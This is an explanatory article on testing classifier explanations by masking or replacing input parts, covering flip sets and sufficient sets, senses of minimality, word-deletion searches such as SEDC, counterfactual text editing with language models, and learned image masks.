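# Critical Regions and Critical Tokens: Testing Explanations by Whether Masking or Replacing Input Parts Changes a Classifier's Decision

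## What makes part of an input critical to a classifier's decision?

A critical region of an image, or a critical token set in a text, is a small part of the input whose removal or replacement changes a classifier's decision. For example, if painting over a dog's muzzle changes the answer from "beagle" to "sofa", the muzzle was critical to the "beagle" decision. Some researchers search for the smallest such part and offer it as an explanation of the decision. Others take an explanation produced by another method, mask the parts it highlights, and check whether the decision changes.

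("Critical token" has a separate meaning in research on language models that reason step by step: a token in the model's own output after which the model almost never reaches the right answer. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) uses the phrase that way.)

### Scores, decisions and parts

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam and not spam, or the thousand object categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Most classifiers compute a score for every class, and the decision is the class with the highest score. Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) write this as ĉ = arg max y_c, where y_c is the score for class c, in *DD-CAM*, a method for explaining image models. With two classes, a single score and a threshold are enough. Software often rescales the scores into probabilities, and the probability of the chosen class is the model's confidence.

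A classifier's confidence can fall sharply without changing its decision. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a photograph that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels "washbasin" with confidence 0.6. When they mask all but a very small set of pixels, the label is still "washbasin", but with confidence 0.04. With a thousand classes sharing the probability, 4% can still be the highest. A decision flip therefore means a change in the predicted class, not just a drop in confidence.

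Researchers choose what counts as a part. An image can be divided into pixels, square patches (a vision transformer, a common kind of image model, typically uses 196 of them), or superpixels, which are irregular clumps of similar neighbouring pixels. A text can be divided into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Khadka and colleagues also switch off feature maps inside the network, which are the grids of numbers that its last convolutional layer passes to the classifying layers. The choice of part affects any claim about size, because a set with as few patches as possible may still contain thousands of pixels that don't affect the decision.

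Many explanation methods output an attribution rather than a set of parts. An attribution gives each pixel, patch or token a number for how much it mattered to the prediction, and for images it is usually called a saliency map. Sorting the numbers gives a ranking. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, found this format unhelpful for long texts. A web page can have thousands of words with non-zero scores, and a reader can't tell from the scores which combination of words led to the decision.

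### What must go, and what is enough

Write C(x) for the class of input x, and x∖E for the input with the parts in E removed. Then E is a flip set if

C(x∖E) ≠ C(x).

The definition is Martens and Provost's, except that they also require E to be minimal. By contrast, a set S is sufficient if the classifier gives the same class when everything except S is removed.

Both notions have several names, which can be confusing. In logic-based work, a flip set is called a contrastive explanation or a necessary reason, and a sufficient set is called an abductive explanation, a prime implicant or a sufficient reason. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) gives a medical example of a sufficient reason, in which a classifier judges a patient susceptible to a disease and the facts that she is at least 55 and has blood type A guarantee that decision. For images, *Sufficient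 and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) credits Dabkowski and Gal with the terms "smallest destroying region" and "smallest sufficient region".

The two questions can have different answers, as the film review "dull plot but superb gripping acting" shows. Suppose a linear classifier adds up a fixed weight for each word, plus a constant called the bias, and labels the review "positive" if the sum is above 0. The bias is −0.5, and the weights are +2.5 for "superb", +2.0 for "gripping", +0.2 for "acting", −1.2 for "dull", and 0 for "plot" and "but".

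| Words removed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | positive |
| superb | 0.5 | positive |
| gripping | 1.0 | positive |
| superb, gripping | −1.5 | negative |
| everything except superb | 2.0 | positive |
| everything except gripping | 1.5 | positive |
| everything | −0.5 | negative |

No single deletion flips the decision, but deleting "superb" and "gripping" together does. If "gripping" stays, the score is lowest when only "gripping" and "dull" are left, at −0.5 + 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.3. If "superb" stays, the lowest score is 0.8. Both scores are positive, so every flip set must contain both words, and {superb, gripping} is the only minimal one. The same sums show that either word alone is sufficient, whichever of the other words stay.

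What must go for the review to stop being positive? Both words. What is enough to make it positive? Either. A reader who hears only that "superb" is sufficient might expect the verdict to collapse without it, and it doesn't. A reader who hears only about the pair might conclude that the classifier needed both words, which is also false. (The answers constrain each other, since a flip set here must break up every sufficient set, one half of a duality that matters for proofs of minimality.)

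Kelly and Chockler call a minimal flip set a necessary explanation, although the positive verdict requires only that at least one member of the set remain. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) instead calls a single feature value necessary if changing that feature alone can change the output. If deletion is the only change allowed, neither "superb" nor "gripping" is necessary by this test.

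The pair is also sufficient. With only "superb gripping" left, the score is 4.0, higher than the full review's 3.0 because "dull" no longer lowers it. Kelly and Chockler call a set complete when it is both sufficient and necessary and no strict subset of it is both. In their washbasin example, confidence also rises, from 0.6 for the whole photograph to 0.757 for a complete set of pixels.

Backups of this kind are a known problem for any method that removes one part at a time. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes how to generate a pair of image features such that either one alone produces the same output as both, so removing one has no effect while the other is present. *TempShap* (2026), on time-series forecasting, reports that one-at-a-time removal credits a redundant pair with only about half of its joint value, because the remaining copy compensates for the missing one. The review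 is a milder case, because removing each word changes the score by that word's full contribution but leaves the decision the same.

Sufficient sets can also overlap. In an example from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), "tastes good" and "tastes refreshing" are each minimal and sufficient for the same prediction. Many methods return only one such set, and a method that looks for sets with no word in common would miss one of these two because both contain "tastes". *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) argues that a single prediction can have more than one true explanation. Its example compares two methods that measure different properties of the same model. The minimal sufficient set contains "very" and "good" but not "nice". Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the combinations it could join, give "nice" about three times the weight of "very".

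All the sums so far assumed that removed words vanish. Under the logic-based definitions in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), a set is sufficient only if the class stays the same whatever values the other features take, and contrastive if some change to the set's own values alters the class. Suppose any word of the review can be replaced by any other, and repeated words count each time. Swapping "superb" for a second "dull" gives 3.0 − 2.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, so changing a single word now flips the decision. Keeping "superb" and turning the other five words into "dull" gives 2.0 − 6.0 = −4.0, so "superb" is no longer sufficient. The definition of a critical set must therefore include the replacement operator, the rule for what takes the place of a masked part. With images, some replacement must always be chosen, because a pixel cannot be removed.

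### Three senses of "minimal"

Almost everyone who defines a critical set requires it to be minimal, since the whole input is always a sufficient set and usually a flip set. The term "minimal" can refer to three different requirements.

A minimum-size set has the fewest elements of any set with the property. A subset-minimal set has no proper subset with the property. A 1-minimal set loses the property if any single element is removed, though a smaller subset may still have it. The three definitions agree for the review's flip set, but not in general.

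A subset-minimal set is not always minimum-size, even in very well-behaved classifiers. Bassan and colleagues give the function "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃", with all three features switched on. Fixing x₁ guarantees the output. Fixing x₂ and x₃ together also does, but fixing either alone does not, so {x₂, x₃} is subset-minimal despite being twice the size of {x₁}. There can also be a great many subset-minimal sets: in a majority vote over eleven yes-or-no features, all set to yes, any six are sufficient and no five are, which gives 462 sets. Finding a minimum-size set means comparing all such candidates, and *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which deals with linear classifiers, notes that this generally makes it harder than finding a subset-minimal one.

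A 1-minimal flip set can fail to be subset-minimal only if the classifier is not monotone, where monotone here means that removing more parts never undoes a flip. Suppose a monotone classifier had a 1-minimal flip set E with a smaller flip set F inside it. Dropping an element of E that is not in F would leave a set that still contains F, so by monotonicity that set would also flip the decision. This contradicts the 1-minimality of E. For monotone classifiers, then, checking that no single element can be dropped is enough to show that a flip set is subset-minimal.

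Real classifiers are often not monotone. If the review classifier's bias is raised from −0.5 to +0.5, deleting "superb" and "gripping" still flips the decision, with a score of −0.5, but deleting "dull" as well raises the score to +0.7 and makes the verdict positive again. With a linear classifier, this can't make a 1-minimal flip set misleading. If putting back any one word restores the positive verdict, every word in the set has a positive weight, so putting back several only raises the score further.

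That protection no longer holds when parts interact, because a 1-minimal set can then contain a smaller set that also flips the decision. For example, a classifier might answer "positive" exactly when an odd number of three particular words appear. If a text contains all three, deleting them all flips the decision. Putting any one back restores the original decision, so the set of three is 1-minimal. But deleting only one word also flips the decision, because it leaves two, an even number.

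This example is artificial, but image models behave erratically in the same way. Kelly and Chockler start from a set of pixels that ResNet50 labels "ladybug" when the rest of the photograph is masked. When they add a few more pixels from the photograph (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text), the label changes to "adolescent newt". ResNet50 labels the whole photograph "ladybug" again. The strict definition of Bassan and colleagues rules this out, because if fixing some features guarantees the class however the other features change, fixing more of them still does. The problem arises when a method tests only one filler, or asks for a guarantee with some probability below 1.

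People settle for 1-minimality because it takes far fewer tests to confirm than subset-minimality. For a set of 20 elements, confirming subset-minimality by testing alone takes 2²⁰ − 2 tests, a little over a million, while confirming 1-minimality takes 20. The term "1-minimality" comes from *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002), which describes a procedure for shrinking a file that crashes a program down to the few characters responsible. Khadka and colleagues apply the same procedure to image models, with the same guarantee of 1-minimality, and state that the result need not be the smallest set.

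Other papers switch between these senses. Martens and Provost's formal definition requires that no proper subset of E be a flip set, which is subset-minimality. When they restate the problem with a binary mask, they ask only what happens when any bit returns to zero, which is 1-minimality if read as testing one bit at a time.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, for instance when a judge is reading a prediction about reoffending.

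Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people work better with the explanation doesn't test faithfulness either. The two authors imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

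Masking can test an explanation without relying on human taste. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map over the input as a claim about which parts matter more. If the claim is right, erasing the highest-ranked parts should change the decision, and erasing the lowest-ranked parts should not. Suppose a highlighter marks "dull plot" as the reason for the positive verdict on the review. Erasing those two words raises the score from 3.0 to 4.2, which is evidence against the claim.

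The test can also reject an accurate explanation. "Superb" has the largest weight in the classifier, but erasing it doesn't change the decision because "gripping" is still there. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing it, the assumption behind such tests, that the parts of an input contribute independently. Even independence isn't quite enough, because the review's words contribute independently to the score, but the threshold makes the effect of deleting one word depend on the others. As of November 2026, researchers had not settled the matter. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since different tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

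### Searching and scoring

The two uses of masking differ mostly in what remains to be checked. If a search returns {superb, gripping} as a flip set, we already know that replacing those words changes the classifier's decision, but we still have to check whether the set is minimal and whether the replacement was fair. If a saliency method returns a ranking, we still have to mask the top-ranked parts of the input to find out whether the decision changes.

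A masking score can be used both to test an explanation and to find one. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) observes that the score depends only on the input, the explanation and the model's outputs, so anyone who can compute it can also search for the explanation that maximises it. For one such metric, which measures whether removing the top-ranked token flips the decision, the paper proves that removing each token in turn and ranking the tokens by the effect is optimal. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) similarly turns two widely used masking scores into search objectives. An explanation found this way will do well on the score used to find it, so that result is not independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

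## How are the critical words of a text found?

Advertisers don't want their brands to appear beside pornography, so some firms run web pages through a classifier before placing ads on them. When the classifier blocks a page, someone may have to explain why. Martens and Provost explained such decisions by finding a set of words whose removal would make the classifier let the page through. For one page the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". The front page of an adult site often greets visitors and asks them to confirm their age, which would explain why "welcome" is in the set.

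Martens and Provost call a subset-minimal flip set like this one an explanation. A complete search for one tries every word, then every pair, then every triple, until the classifier's decision flips. A page with 100 distinct words has 4,950 pairs and about 17 trillion sets of ten, and each test means running the classifier again. Each extra word doubles the number of possible sets, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the document. Martens and Provost suggest a complete search only for very short texts, such as search queries and tweets.

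### A search that follows the score

Their alternative is SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification). It needs the classifier's score for each altered document, but no access to the classifier's internals. The steps are:

1. Delete each word on its own and record the new score. Any word whose deletion flips the class is an explanation by itself. The others become candidates.
2. Take the candidate whose deletion moved the score furthest towards the other class, and form every set that adds one more word to it.
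3. Discard any of these sets that contain an explanation already found, since they can't be minimal.
4. Test the rest. Sets that flip the class are explanations, and the others become candidates too.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after 30 rounds.

Take the film review from the previous section, "dull plot but superb gripping acting". The six single deletions don't flip the verdict. Deleting "superb" lowers the score most, from 3.0 to 0.5, so SEDC pairs "superb" with each of the other five words and finds that deleting "gripping" as well brings the score to −1.5. That takes 11 tests, while trying all single words and all pairs would take 21. (Researchers have since run the same search on segments of images, which the next section covers.)

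For a linear classifier with two classes, the first explanation SEDC finds is always a minimum-size one. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score, so deleting it has the same effect regardless of which other words have been deleted. SEDC deletes the word with the largest contribution first, then the next largest, and so on, so its first k deletions lower the score as much as any k deletions could. If the class first changes after k deletions, no set of k − 1 deletions could have changed it, so k is the minimum. This also holds if the classifier uses word counts, or counts that give rare words extra weight, because deleting a word still subtracts a fixed amount.

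With a nonlinear classifier, the effect of deleting a word can depend on which other words remain. Suppose a page keeps a high "adult" score as long as it contains either "nude" or "hardcore". Deleting one of them changes nothing, but deleting both flips the class. Suppose three other words each add a little to the score, and deleting all three also flips the class. SEDC will start with those three, because they are the only words whose individual deletion changes the score, and will return the set of three before it tries the pair. The guarantee can also fail with more than two classes, even if every score is linear. Deleting a word may lower the scores of the leading class and the runner-up equally, so the word that lowers the leading score most isn't always the best one to delete.

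Martens and Provost tried to fix this with a local search, which replaces two words of an explanation with one other word, three with two, and so on. It shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, each by one word, and took up to two hours per explanation, so they left it out of their main results. The low rate is limited evidence that the explanations were already as short as possible, because they skipped any search that involved more than 5,000 combinations. By their count, replacing three words on a 100-word page already involves 147,440, so they could have missed much shorter explanations on longer pages.

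### What the search found on web pages

Martens and Provost used 25,706 web pages, half of them adult, with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. They trained two support vector machines, a type of classifier that was standard for text before deep learning. The linear one classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly. The other used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which lets the effect of one word depend on others, and classified 93.3% correctly.

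A list of the highest-weighted words would have to be long to explain many of the classifier's decisions. Martens and Provost tested such lists on 100 pages that the classifier had labelled adult, counting a page as explained if some set of words on the list formed an explanation for it. Explaining half the pages took more than 2,000 words, and even "porn" was not among the top 700. The list had to be this long because different pages were adult for different reasons. One page's explanations, for example, consisted entirely of Spanish words.

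SEDC's explanations for single pages were much shorter:

| | Linear | RBF |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with an explanation of at most 30 words | 84% | 82% |
| Average size of the smallest explanation | 15.1 words | 11.1 words |
| Average time to the first explanation | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

The RBF model took longer because SEDC runs the classifier many times, and each run was slower. When SEDC found no explanation, the page often contained too much evidence for 30 deletions to change the classifier's decision.

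The classifier's mistakes were easier to explain than its correct decisions. For the linear model, 90.3% of the pages wrongly labelled adult had an explanation, with an average of 9.2 words, compared with 76.0% and 15.3 words for the pages correctly labelled adult. The classifier wrongly labelled one page adult because of two words, "searches" and "airline". Other apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. The classifier gave one page its human label of "non-adult" only after 35 words were deleted, including "hardcore", "nudity" and "porn".

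### Following a ranking, or deleting many words at once

An approach that takes less computation is to rank the words with an attribution method and delete them in order, starting with the top-ranked word, until the class changes. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) compared this with SEDC in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, using rankings from two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME deletes random selections of words from the text thousands of times and fits a linear model to the classifier's scores. SHAP works similarly, but weights the altered copies so that the linear model's coefficients approximate Shapley values. Three of the study's 13 data sets contained texts, and the other ten recorded behaviour, such as Facebook likes or films watched.

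On the texts, the three methods differed mainly in speed. Each explained at least 98.9% of the documents, with a median of one or two words. SEDC's median time was under 0.2 seconds, while the other two took up to about three seconds. The methods' word rankings reduced the number of deletions needed to flip the linear classifier's decision on newsgroup posts, from a median of 11 when words were deleted at random to two with any of the three methods.

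SEDC did worse on some of the behavioural data. Across all 13 data sets, it explained an average of 88.7% of the nonlinear models' decisions, compared with 92.7% for LIME's rankings and 90.6% for SHAP's. On the Facebook data, SEDC explained 70%, while LIME's rankings reached 94%. Ramon and colleagues attribute this to cases where no single deletion changes the score. SEDC then picks a feature at random and can reach its limit of 50 rounds without finding a flip. LIME deletes many features at once, so it can detect joint effects that single deletions miss. However, neither LIME's nor SHAP's ranking guarantees a minimal set, because a word near the top of the list may be unnecessary once later ones are removed.

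The text classifiers in this comparison were support vector machines too, so the near-perfect results may not carry over to classifiers built on pretrained language models such as BERT. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives an example in which a classifier labels the sentence "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" as positive with a confidence of 1.0, no matter which single word is deleted. SEDC would therefore have no basis for choosing its first word.

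*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) presents FRED, a method that starts by deleting several words at once. FRED makes about 3,000 copies of the text and changes each word in each copy with a probability of one half. It can replace the word with a placeholder or with a random word that has the same part of speech and the opposite sentiment. To measure the importance of a set of words, FRED compares the classifier's average confidence over all the copies with its average over the copies in which every word in the set has changed. It then returns the smallest set, of at most ten words, that lowers the average confidence by a chosen share, 15% by default.

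The ten-word limit determines the number of copies. Ten given words all change in about one copy in 1,024, so with 3,000 copies there is a 95% chance that all ten change together in at least one copy. The estimate for a ten-word set therefore rests on about three copies, which makes it very noisy.

FRED's sets only have to lower the classifier's confidence by 15%, so they may not be flip sets. They can also contain more words than a flip requires. With the threshold raised to 50%, FRED returns "decent" and "great" for "poor drinks, decent food, great service". But the classifier labels one of the altered copies, "poor drinks bad food great service", negative even though only "decent" has changed.

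Lopardo and colleagues report that FRED's explanations are more faithful than those of its rivals, but some of the advantage comes from masking more words. On film reviews, with a classifier built on RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), masking the words FRED selected lowered confidence by an average of 0.249, compared with 0.219 for LIME. FRED's words made up 6.9% of each review and LIME's made up 3.8%. When FRED used opposite-sentiment replacements, its sets were as short as LIME's and the drop in confidence was 0.209.

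### From deleting words to rewriting them

Deleting words has two drawbacks that no search method can fix. It leaves broken sentences unlike those the classifier was trained on, and it can't add evidence that a text lacks. Because of the second drawback, Martens and Provost mostly left aside the question of why a page had *not* been flagged. The classifier may have detected no sign of adult content, in which case there is nothing useful to delete.

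Rewriting avoids both problems. It aims to produce a counterfactual, a lightly edited version of the text that the classifier puts in a different class. For example, "I liked the movie" might become "I hated the movie". Researchers usually judge counterfactuals by label flip rate, closeness and fluency. The label flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted class changes after editing. Closeness is measured by either the share of words changed or a similarity score between the two texts. Fluency is often measured by perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text poorly, so lower values mean more natural wording.

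Replacement makes the search harder because each position has thousands of possible words. In *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, Pope and Fern (2021) use a language model to propose 30 substitutes for each position. They narrow down the positions to change using gradients, which show how sensitive the classifier's score is to each word. Then they test substitutes in random combinations and estimate how much each one contributes alongside others, which helps with the joint effects that cause problems for SEDC. Finally, a beam search adds substitutions until the predicted class changes, keeping the 15 best partial edits at each step.

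When allowed to change up to 15% of the tokens, the method failed on 4.2% of short film reviews for a RoBERTa classifier, and its successful edits changed 3.1% of the tokens on average. HotFlip, an older method that chooses substitutes by gradient alone, failed on 7.1% even after Pope and Fern tuned it. HotFlip's edits also read less naturally, with a perplexity of 122 compared with 72 for the newer method.

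Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, replaced whole stretches of text. They first masked the words with the largest gradients and trained a language model, T5, to fill the gaps, given the remaining text and a class label. To explain a decision, MiCE masks words in the same way but gives T5 the label of a different class. It uses binary search to look for a small share of the text to mask, up to 55%, and stops as soon as the classifier gives the new label.

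MiCE flipped every film review in the test, 99.2% of newsgroup posts and 91.5% of multiple-choice reading questions. Its edits were fluent but not small, changing 17% of the words in the reviews and 33% in the reading questions. When Ross and colleagues trained the editor on randomly masked text instead of using gradients to choose the masked words, it still flipped every review but changed 26% of the words. For the reading questions, the flip rate fell to 79.9%. Gradients therefore helped to keep the edits small on the reviews and to flip more labels on the reading questions, which were the harder task.

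One edit changed "7/10" to "4/10" at the end of an enthusiastic film review, and the classifier's verdict became negative although the rest of the review was still full of praise. To check whether this was an isolated case, Ross and colleagues looked at the 902 reviews whose verdicts MiCE had flipped by changing at most 5% of the words. Ratings were among the tokens that MiCE removed and inserted far more often than their frequency would predict. The classifier seems to have learned to give ratings more weight than the rest of the text. Human editors, working on 76 other reviews, made edits of about the same size as MiCE's but mostly changed different words.

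Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE doesn't guarantee minimal edits, despite its name. The search stops at the first edit that flips the classifier's decision and never checks whether part of that edit would have been enough. Checking is also harder than with deletion, because undoing half of a rewritten phrase can produce nonsense. The search was also slow, taking about 15 seconds per review.

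### Do attributions help a language model edit?

Later methods ask a large language model to make the edit, but the model may write a text that a person would classify differently while the label from the classifier under study stays the same. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared five methods on a BERT classifier. They found that methods that used the classifier's gradients to choose substitutes flipped the label reliably, while those that relied on language models wrote more natural text but often failed to flip it.

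One remedy is to tell the language model which words matter. Language models are poor at working this out for themselves: when Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FitCF*, had Llama 3 8B list the important words in news stories, the list included words that weren't in the story in 64.5% of cases. FitCF therefore takes the words from attributions computed on a BERT classifier. Its developers found a strong correlation between the faithfulness of the attributions and the quality of the edits. But they measured flips with the language model that had written the edits, not with BERT, so the flip rates show how often that model changed its own label. (Counterfactuals that a model writes about itself raise separate problems, which a later section takes up.)

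A second remedy is to let the classifier check each attempt. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, do this with a system called iFlip. A language model edits the text, and the classifier labels the result. If the label isn't the target, the language model tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the most important words, or a written critique by the language model. The loop stops at the first success because later rounds sometimes undid the flip when the researchers let it continue.

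The table shows results for a BERT classifier, with Llama 3.3 70B as the editor. The maximum similarity is 1, for texts with the same meaning.

| Method | Reviews: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity | News: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no guidance | 92.4% | 0.868 | 34.9 | 41.6% | 0.707 | 56.6 |
| One attempt, important words given | 88.7% | 0.869 | 52.8 | 52.6% | 0.694 | 122.4 |
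| iFlip, important words (SHAP) | 99.6% | 0.878 | 34.3 | 86.0% | 0.481 | 46.1 |
| iFlip, written critique | 99.6% | 0.895 | 36.9 | 90.0% | 0.527 | 63.9 |

iFlip flips the classifier's decision on nearly all film reviews without straying further from the original text. On news stories, which have four possible topics, it doubles the flip rate of unguided editing, but similarity to the original falls from about 0.7 to about 0.5. At that point the language model has rewritten much of the story, and the edit no longer isolates a few critical words. Flipping is harder still when the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. Editing the first sentence with a written critique flipped only 56.6% of these cases.

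It is less clear that the important words help. Wang and colleagues also gave a smaller editor, OLMo 2 7B, random words or the least important ones as feedback. On news stories, the flip rate was 80.2% with SHAP's top words, 79.4% with random words and 77.0% with SHAP's bottom words. When the editor had to change the first sentence of a pair, random words did better than SHAP's top words, 67.2% to 58.7%. Averaged over all the tests, giving the editor the most important words rather than the least important ones raised the flip rate by only about 1%, though it reduced editing by 11%.

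The researchers' explanation is that language models often ignore the list and rephrase entire sentences. MiCE's editor could only fill the gaps it was given, so the choice of gaps mattered. An editor that is free to change anything can flip the label whether or not the highlighted words were critical, so its flip rate is weak evidence about the attribution that guided it.

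## How are the critical regions of an image found?

Text is already divided into words, but an image must be divided into parts before it can be searched. Single pixels are a poor choice of part because there are so many of them. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so a complete search becomes impractical once it reaches pairs. Pixels also mean little on their own. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, note that changing a single pixel can sometimes fool a classifier, but showing someone that pixel would explain little about the decision.

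The simplest way to divide an image is to cut it into equal squares, but these often slice through objects. Superpixel algorithms such as quick shift and SLIC tend to follow visible edges, and may divide a photograph into a few dozen segments. The segment borders limit what a search can find. If a segment is too large, every explanation that includes it also includes pixels that don't matter. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of brain scans in which LIME did poorly because its segments had no medical meaning.

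A search can also work inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier outputs a coarse grid of cells, each holding a long list of numbers, and a search can switch off or replace cells or whole feature maps. There are far fewer of these than pixels, and zero is a natural "off" value for them. However, each cell depends on a much larger area of the image than the square it sits over, so a cell can be critical to the decision even if the pixels directly beneath it are not.

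### Removing segments until the class changes

Vermeire and Martens adapted SEDC, the word-deletion search from the previous section, to images. Their version removes a segment by painting over it, for example with the average colour of the image or a blurred copy of the segment. The choice of filler can change the result, as a later section discusses. As with words, the search keeps extending the set of segments whose removal has lowered the predicted class's score most, but it stops at the first round in which removing a set changes the predicted class. If several sets in that round do so, it returns the one that lowered the score most.

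In one example, MobileNet V2, a small image classifier, labels a photograph "chihuahua". Quick shift divides the photograph into 37 segments, and painting over two of them near the nose changes the label to "French bulldog". The search takes at least 73 tests to find this pair, while testing every segment and every pair would take 703. The explanation also included the nose when Vermeire and Martens used squares or SLIC segments, and when they filled segments with blur or random pixels.

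Because image classifiers are nonlinear, the set may contain unnecessary segments. To find out how often this happens, Vermeire and Martens checked the subsets of the explanations for 100 photographs of cats. In 96 cases the explanation was subset-minimal, and in two cases a smaller set was enough. They stopped checking the remaining two explanations, which had 16 and 23 segments, after 15 seconds each. The larger one had more than eight million subsets.

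They also compared SEDC with LIME and SHAP on 100 cat photographs, removing as many of each method's top-ranked segments as SEDC had needed to flip the class. This flipped the class in 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP. SEDC's figure is 100% only because it searches until it finds a flip. The comparison also puts LIME and SHAP at a disadvantage, since a ranking that needs one more segment than SEDC counts as a failure. SEDC's advantage in speed is more informative. It took 2.8 seconds on average, against 26 for LIME and 35 for SHAP. It also returns the same segments every time, while LIME and SHAP depend on random samples and often chose different segments when run again.

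When a classifier has a thousand classes, people often want to know why it chose one class over a particular other. Heat maps can be useless for this. For the chihuahua photograph, layer-wise relevance propagation, a popular attribution method, produced nearly identical maps for "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and "tennis ball". SEDC-T, a variant of the search, takes a target class and picks the segments whose removal most raises the target's score relative to the predicted class's. Vermeire and Martens ran it on 30 photographs of tigers that the classifier had labelled "tiger cat". In 29 of them, it found segments whose removal changed the label to "tiger". In the two examples they show, the segments were parts of the tiger, not the background.

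SEDC-T can fail because removing parts of an image only helps a class that already has some support in the rest of the image. Painting over parts of a tiger can change the classifier's decision to "tiger", but is unlikely to change it to "fire engine".

### Learning a mask by gradient descent

SEDC adds one segment at a time. If the network's gradients are available, a search can instead adjust the whole mask at once. In the method of Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, a mask m gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 deletes it fully, usually by heavy blurring. Write Φ(x; m) for the image x after masking, and f_c for the network's score for class c. The "deletion game" looks for the mask that minimises

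λ · Σ(1 − m) + f_c(Φ(x; m)).

The first term charges for every pixel deleted and the second for whatever class score remains, so a good mask destroys the score by deleting little. The "preservation game" minimises

λ · Σm − f_c(Φ(x; m)),

which charges for every pixel kept and rewards a high score. The number λ sets the price of a pixel. In both games, gradient descent changes the mask a little at each of about 300 steps.

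Without changes, these objectives produce bad explanations, because neural networks react strongly to certain unnatural patterns and gradient descent is good at finding them. When Fong and Vedaldi tried to delete a cup, the mask had swirls along the rim. When they tried to delete a pole, the mask had sharp artefacts in the sky and did not touch the pole. Both masks lowered the score by exploiting a weakness of the network, so they did not show which part of the photograph it normally relies on.

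Their remedy was to make such patterns hard to draw. They learned the mask on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells and enlarged it smoothly, shifted the image by a few random pixels at each step, and charged for abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. The full objective for the deletion game is

λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ|∇m|^β + E_τ[f_c(Φ(x_τ; m))],

where ∇m is the change in the mask from one cell to the next, x_τ is the image shifted by τ, and E_τ is the average over shifts. With these changes the masks settled on recognisable parts, such as the face of a Pekinese dog or the upper half of a truck. A rival method had highlighted the truck's back bumper, but when Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the score for the truck rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

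A learned mask is not guaranteed to be minimal, because gradient descent may settle on a mask that is only better than similar masks. It may not be a flip set either, because the objective favours a low score but doesn't require the class to change. The mask's size also depends on λ, which the user has to choose. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes the dependence on λ by fixing the mask's area first. The method finds the mask that maximises the score for each area, then picks the smallest area whose score reaches a set level. In one example, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping the whole image.

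Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, present a recent version called SEAMS. It aims to keep the network's output the same, so it penalises a rise in the class score as well as a fall. The objective is

E‖g(A(x̃)) − g(x)‖² + λ · α.

Here g is the output to preserve, such as a class probability, x̃ is the masked image, and A applies random crops, rotations and colour changes. The budget α limits how much of the image can stay visible, and the method learns it along with the mask. Because the mask values share this budget, raising some lowers the rest, and most end up close to 0 or 1. The method fills the hidden area with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the image.

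To test the masks, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top-ranked 10% of pixels and estimated the rest from their surroundings. With SEAMS, the average probability of the original class was 74.2% and 76.3% on two vision transformers, compared with 56.4% and 58.9% for the best rival method. SEAMS had an advantage over methods optimised for other properties, because it optimises for sufficiency, which the test measures. But the extremal masks are also optimised for sufficiency, and they reached only 23.7% and 26.2% with the same number of network runs.

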